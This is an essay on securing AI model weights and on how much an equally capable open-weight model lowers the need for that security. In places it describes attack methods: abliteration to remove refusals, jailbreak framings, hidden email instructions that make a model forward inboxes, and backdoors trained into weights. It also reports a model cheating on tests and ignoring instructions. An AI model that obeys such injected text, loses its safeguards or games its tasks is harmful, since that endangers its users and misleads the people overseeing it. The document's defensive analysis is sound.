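A purely relative rule can also allow weak protection for increasingly capable models. Suppose the rule covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one. That threshold rises four- to fivefold a year. If better training methods also halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, a model just below next year's threshold will have 11 to 14 times the effective compute of a model just below today's. The rule would not require protection for either model, even though next year's may have capabilities that would cause alarm today. A rule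 based on open-weight models has the same weakness if successive releases, each slightly more capable than the last, keep raising the level against which other models are compared.

An absolute floor prevents this, but it also means guarding some models even though people can download equally capable ones for free. For example, the floor might require at least SL3 for every closed model that can give a beginner serious help with a dangerous pathogen. Somebody has to set the floor and revise it, because society may become better at managing a given danger, as Heim and Koessler point out.

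## Does protecting a model matter less once an equal open-weight model exists?

For the most part, protecting a model does matter less if the thief wants its abilities and the open-weight model is equally good at whatever he plans to do. But weights contain more than abilities, and an intruder can do more with them than copy them.

### The case for guarding it less

Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that the limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, during which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

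Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because it considered the model so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After that, anyone could download them. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) gives Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built a complete attack in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

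A gang that wants to carry out such attacks could try to break into Anthropic, or it could download GLM-5.3. Criminals do use open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. If the downloaded model is as good as the stolen one, the theft causes no additional harm for security to prevent. The EU's exemption is based on the same reasoning.

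Meanwhile, protecting a model's weights slows employees down every day. They wait for permission to work with the weights, and strict caps on outgoing data can interfere with legitimate work. A company also has a limited number of people who can investigate suspicious access, and those assigned to a model with a free open-weight equal aren't available to watch a newer model that has none.

Restricting a model that an open-weight model has matched can also hurt defenders. Any attacker can run GLM-5.3, but a hospital outside Anthropic's selected group can't use Mythos Preview. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is a better argument for wider access than for weaker security, because Anthropic could let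 every hospital use Mythos Preview as a service and still protect the weights.

### Ord's argument about running costs

Stolen weights could lose value even if nobody publishes an equal model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) points out that developers can get better answers by using more computing power in training or by letting the finished model work longer on each question. He then imagines that training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing power used on each question grows a hundredfold.

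By Ord's rule of thumb, using a hundred times more computation to answer each question improves the answers about as much as 25 times more training would. That improvement comes from running the model for longer, so a thief who steals the weights saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimates that this cost falls by three quarters each year. If it started at the $78 million reported for GPT-4, the theft would save about $20 million after one year, $5 million after two and $1.2 million after three. The thief would still have to pay for the extra computation on each question.

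Ord compares the two costs with a simple formula. Let *N* be the number of parameters in the model, *D* the number of tokens in its training data, *d* the number of questions people ask it and *I* the number of tokens it generates per question. Leaving out the later stages of training, the total computing power is roughly

*C ≈ N × D + d × N × I*

A thief avoids the cost of training the model but still pays to run it. Running costs exceed training costs once the number of tokens generated per question (*d*) times the number of questions (*I*) exceeds the number of training tokens (*D*). Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per question, so the running costs become larger after 10 billion questions. If the model generates a hundred times more tokens per question, this happens after 100 million questions.

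A company that serves the public can reach these numbers, but a gang doesn't need to. A gang that asked 10,000 questions at 100,000 tokens each would use a ten-thousandth of the computing power used to train the model. Ord notes that somebody with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before it noticeably affected the total. An attack on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so a thousand attacks would cost about $85,000. Running costs could deter a rival company or a state that wants to use a stolen model on a huge scale, but they would hardly stop a gang.

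The assumption about training doesn't seem to have held, although the evidence is incomplete. Kumar and Manning, also in 2025, cited growth of four to five times a year in the size of the largest training run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times Ord's figure for a GPT-4-level model. But parameter count alone doesn't determine K3's training compute, which also depends on the amount of data and on how many of the parameters the model uses for each token.

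Ord also considers that developers might use the long thinking during training. They would let a model work on problems for a long time, train it to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its network guided a search through possible moves and then learned to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

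Ord isn't sure that this would work for language models. If it does, the results of that thinking end up in the weights, and a thief gets them without paying for the thinking. Ord's argument would then fail for the models that took the most work to train.

Protecting a model matters less once an equal open-weight model exists, because a thief who could download the open model doesn't save the cost of training by stealing the closed one. The remaining reasons to steal the closed model depend on what it has that the open one lacks.

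### Is it equal at the thing the thief wants to do?

By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 roughly equalled GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. The security firm Irregular then gave these models long attack scenarios in which each step depends on the earlier ones. GLM-5.2 solved none, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did better. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to GLM-5.2's difficulty sustaining a long attack, since it had comparable technical depth on shorter tasks. So a thief who stole GPT-5.2 might have carried out attacks that GLM-5.2 couldn't finish.

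General tests can easily hide such a gap. These are some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 91% |
| Problems from a Stanford mathematics contest | 98% | 96% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39% | 48% |
| Turning browser flaws into attacks | 21% | 38% |

Anyone who compared the models only on science and mathematics would call them equal and might relax the protection of Opus 4.8. But a hacker who stole it would still have gained a much better model for hacking.

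GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cautions that the two tests weren't identical.

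ExploitBench covers attacks on only one component of one browser, so the match between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is less certain than the result suggests. An open-weight model removes this reason for protection only if it is as good in the same dangerous field, on complete attacks as well as isolated tasks. Nobody has measured the lag as well in biology as in cybersecurity, so a developer would mostly be guessing whether an open-weight model had caught up there.

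### Do weak safeguards make the download as useful as the stolen copy?

A thief can cheaply stop an open-weight model from refusing most harmful requests, which may give him less reason to steal a company's internal version that doesn't refuse them. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 with abliteration, which finds the internal signals that accompany refusals and suppresses them. It took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The modified model refused only 2 to 12% of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did as well in science as before and lost only a few percent on some hacking tests.

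Many users don't have to spend the $4,400. Casper and colleagues point out that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A thief who steals an internal version of a model that doesn't refuse requests therefore gains very little if an equally capable open-weight model exists.

The leading Chinese models don't refuse much to begin with. The Next Web reports that when the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both harmless and harmful uses, the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

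In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and known jailbreaks didn't help much. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack. A hacker can get around the refusals in the first test by not stating such a purpose. GLM-5.2 also complied with more sensitive biology requests than the American models CAISI tested.

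Other tests had similar results. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow hacking tasks, but complied when the testers repeated the request a few times. GLM-5.3 did harmful work in 64% of cases when Anthropic pretended the task was part of an authorised security exercise. Supplying the start of the model's reasoning raised this to 92%, and the abliterated version complied every time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has a reason to stress such weaknesses, but GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of Irregular's 13 scenarios either.

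Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. This gives criminals a good reason to prefer GLM-5.3 to Anthropic's public service, but not to stolen Claude weights, because a thief would run Claude without Anthropic's external filters and could probably remove its refusals too. The safeguards make little difference once somebody has the weights of either model, so these findings support relaxing security for a model that an open-weight model truly matches.

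### What if the open-weight model never learned the dangerous part?

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, such as documents about making pathogens more harmful. Abliteration then can't recover that knowledge because the model never learned it, and the model may still score as well as a closed model on general tests.

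The evidence that filtering training data works is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing power for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents. But Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. The effects seem to last longest when developers remove an entire scientific field from the data. It is less clear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Someone with enough suitable data can also fine-tune the missing skill back in.

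Ding and Anderson report that several Chinese developers have nevertheless started to reduce their models' hacking skills. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent later did the same with Hy4. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

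If this continues, open-weight models could keep catching up in general ability while GLM-5.3 remains the best open-weight model at hacking. A company that relaxed security as soon as the general scores matched would then be acting much too early.

### Cheaper answers, design secrets and further training

A thief might also want the closed model if it does the same work more cheaply. In Ord's formula, the cost of answering a question is proportional to *N × I*, so a model with half the parameters that also needs half as many tokens costs a quarter as much to run. But current prices suggest that open-weight models are usually cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

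These figures come from list prices, which can include a profit. A thief pays only for chips and electricity, so a stolen closed model might cost much less to run than the price suggests. But the saving matters only to someone with an enormous amount of work for the model, because a single attack can already cost very little. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combined two known flaws into a working attack on Chrome for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

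A rival developer may care more about how the company built the model. If the rival can work out the architecture from the weights, that could help it build later models. The weights don't directly reveal the training data or training method, which may well be more valuable secrets. An equal open-weight model makes the stolen architecture less valuable, since anyone can study another architecture that performs as well. The stolen architecture could still be worth having if it runs faster or improves more as the model gets larger.

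Rivals may also learn a lot from a model without obtaining its weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested, but did not prove, that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If they are right, Z.ai got much of the benefit from the models' answers alone, and securing the weights would not have prevented it.

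A thief could also use the stolen model as a starting point for further training. An equal open-weight model can be used the same way, and a company that uses it doesn't have to hide where it came from. But two models with equal scores may not learn new skills equally well, and a thief can use both. If the stolen model is better at long attacks, he can have it work through thousands of them and train the open-weight model on the results.

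AlphaGo Zero's network began with random numbers and still became far better than any human, which is some reason to think that the starting point matters less than the training that follows. But a computer can tell who won a game of Go, and most work offers no such clear signal, so a good starting point probably matters more for most work. Few people could make serious use of one in any case, because further training at this scale takes chips and skilled people that most criminals don't have.

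### Private data and attacks on customers

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce them word for word. Irregular saw this when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. Help Net Security reports that in separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code exactly even when the instructions forbade it.

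That code was public, so nobody lost a secret. But a model trained on a hospital's records or a company's private software could reproduce those too. A thief who runs the model on his own machine can query it as often as he likes, with no filter on the answers. An equal open-weight model doesn't reduce this risk, because it wasn't trained on the same private data.

The danger that stolen weights will expose private training data is close to zero for a model trained only on public text. It can be the main reason to protect a model that a business has adapted from an open-weight one, as Fireworks' customers may have done. A business can avoid much of this danger by keeping private data out of the training.

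A thief could also use the weights to attack people who rely on the company's service. Suppose Kestrel reads email for thousands of businesses, and a criminal wants to hide an instruction in a message that makes Kestrel forward the inbox to him. If he experiments through the public service, the company can see his attempts and close his account. With a stolen copy, he can try millions of messages in private. He can also calculate how each change to the wording affects the model's response, which is much faster than guessing. When he finds a message that works, he sends it to the company's customers.

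CAISI's tests of such hijacking show that an attacker who keeps trying can succeed where public attacks fail. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried worked against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test, but for fewer than the closed American models. An attacker with a stolen copy of a model could run as many rounds as he could pay for.

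It is harder to say how much stolen weights would add, because people already find weaknesses in closed models without the weights. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can also patch its live model or put filters around it that the thief doesn't have. But practising on an equal open-weight model is a poor substitute for practising on Kestrel itself, because the two have different weights and an attack that works on one may fail on the other. The danger from stolen weights lasts as long as customers use Kestrel, and some of it may carry over to a successor trained in a similar way.

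### Tampering is a separate problem from theft

Most of the reasons for protection so far concern secrecy, or keeping people from copying the weights. Another reason is integrity, or keeping people from changing them. An intruder who can write to the weights file could train a backdoor into the model, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain signal.

Suppose a bank uses Heron to check payments for fraud. Hardly anyone would bother to steal Heron, since better models are free. But a criminal who secretly trained it to approve any payment with a certain reference number could steal a lot of money. The open-weight rival wouldn't make this harder or less profitable.

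An open-weight model still needs protection from tampering, even though its weights are public. Casper and colleagues note that such models often pass through several rounds of changes by different people, any of whom could add a backdoor. The original developer can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model file. Altering the weights changes the code, so users can check that they have the official version.

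This distinction lets a company relax some measures and keep others. A cap on how fast data can leave the building mainly protects secrecy, so it loses most of its purpose once an open-weight model is as capable in every dangerous field and the company's weights contain no private data. A rule that two people must approve every change to the live model protects integrity. The company should keep that rule for as long as anyone uses the model, even if its only remaining use is to write code or training data for its successor, since a backdoor could spread to the successor that way.

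A model that acts outside its developer's control is a different worry from theft, and the existence of an open-weight equal doesn't settle it.

### The next model behind the same door

A company that releases a better model every few months usually keeps its old and new models in the same buildings, with the same staff looking after them. If it relaxes security for all of them when an open-weight model matches an old one, it exposes the new ones too.

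A company can cause a similar problem by relaxing security only for the old model, because attackers can move from one system to another, as they did at Fireworks. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking directly into the system that holds the new model, and a 30% chance of breaking into a less secure system to which the company has moved the old one. If passwords he finds there let him reach the new model half the time, this second route gives him a 15% chance. If the two routes are independent, his overall chance of getting the new model rises from 10% to about 24%. If the company separates the systems so well that he gets across only one time in thirty, his overall chance rises to only about 11%.

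A company can therefore save money safely if it moves the matched model to separate machines, with separate accounts and no connection back to the secure systems. It could let more researchers study the model there, or let customers run their own copies if the model contains no private data. Dismissing the guards or dismantling the secure facility would be unwise, because the next model may need them in two months and rebuilding could take years. Most of the cost of security comes from these shared protections, so a company that stays ahead saves much less from an open-weight equal than supporters of relaxing security suggest.

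### Which reasons are left?

| Reason to protect the matched model | After an equal open-weight model appears | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves would get its general ability | Disappears | Whether they can run the open-weight model |
| Thieves would save the cost of training | Disappears | Nothing, since the download is free |
| Thieves would get a version without refusals | Almost disappears | Someone spending a few thousand dollars on the open-weight model |
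| It is better in one dangerous field | Weakens, and disappears only if the open-weight model is equal in that field | Tests of complete tasks, and whether the developer filtered out dangerous knowledge |
| It is cheaper to run | Weakens | How much work the thief has for it |
| It reveals design secrets | Weakens | How much better its design is than the published ones |
| It is a starting point for further training | Weakens | Whether the thief has the chips and staff |
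| It has memorised private data | Remains | What the developer trained it on |
| It helps attackers target customers | Remains | Whether customers still use it |
| Somebody could tamper with it | Remains | Whether anyone still relies on it |
| The same defences guard its successor | Remains | How well the company separates the two |
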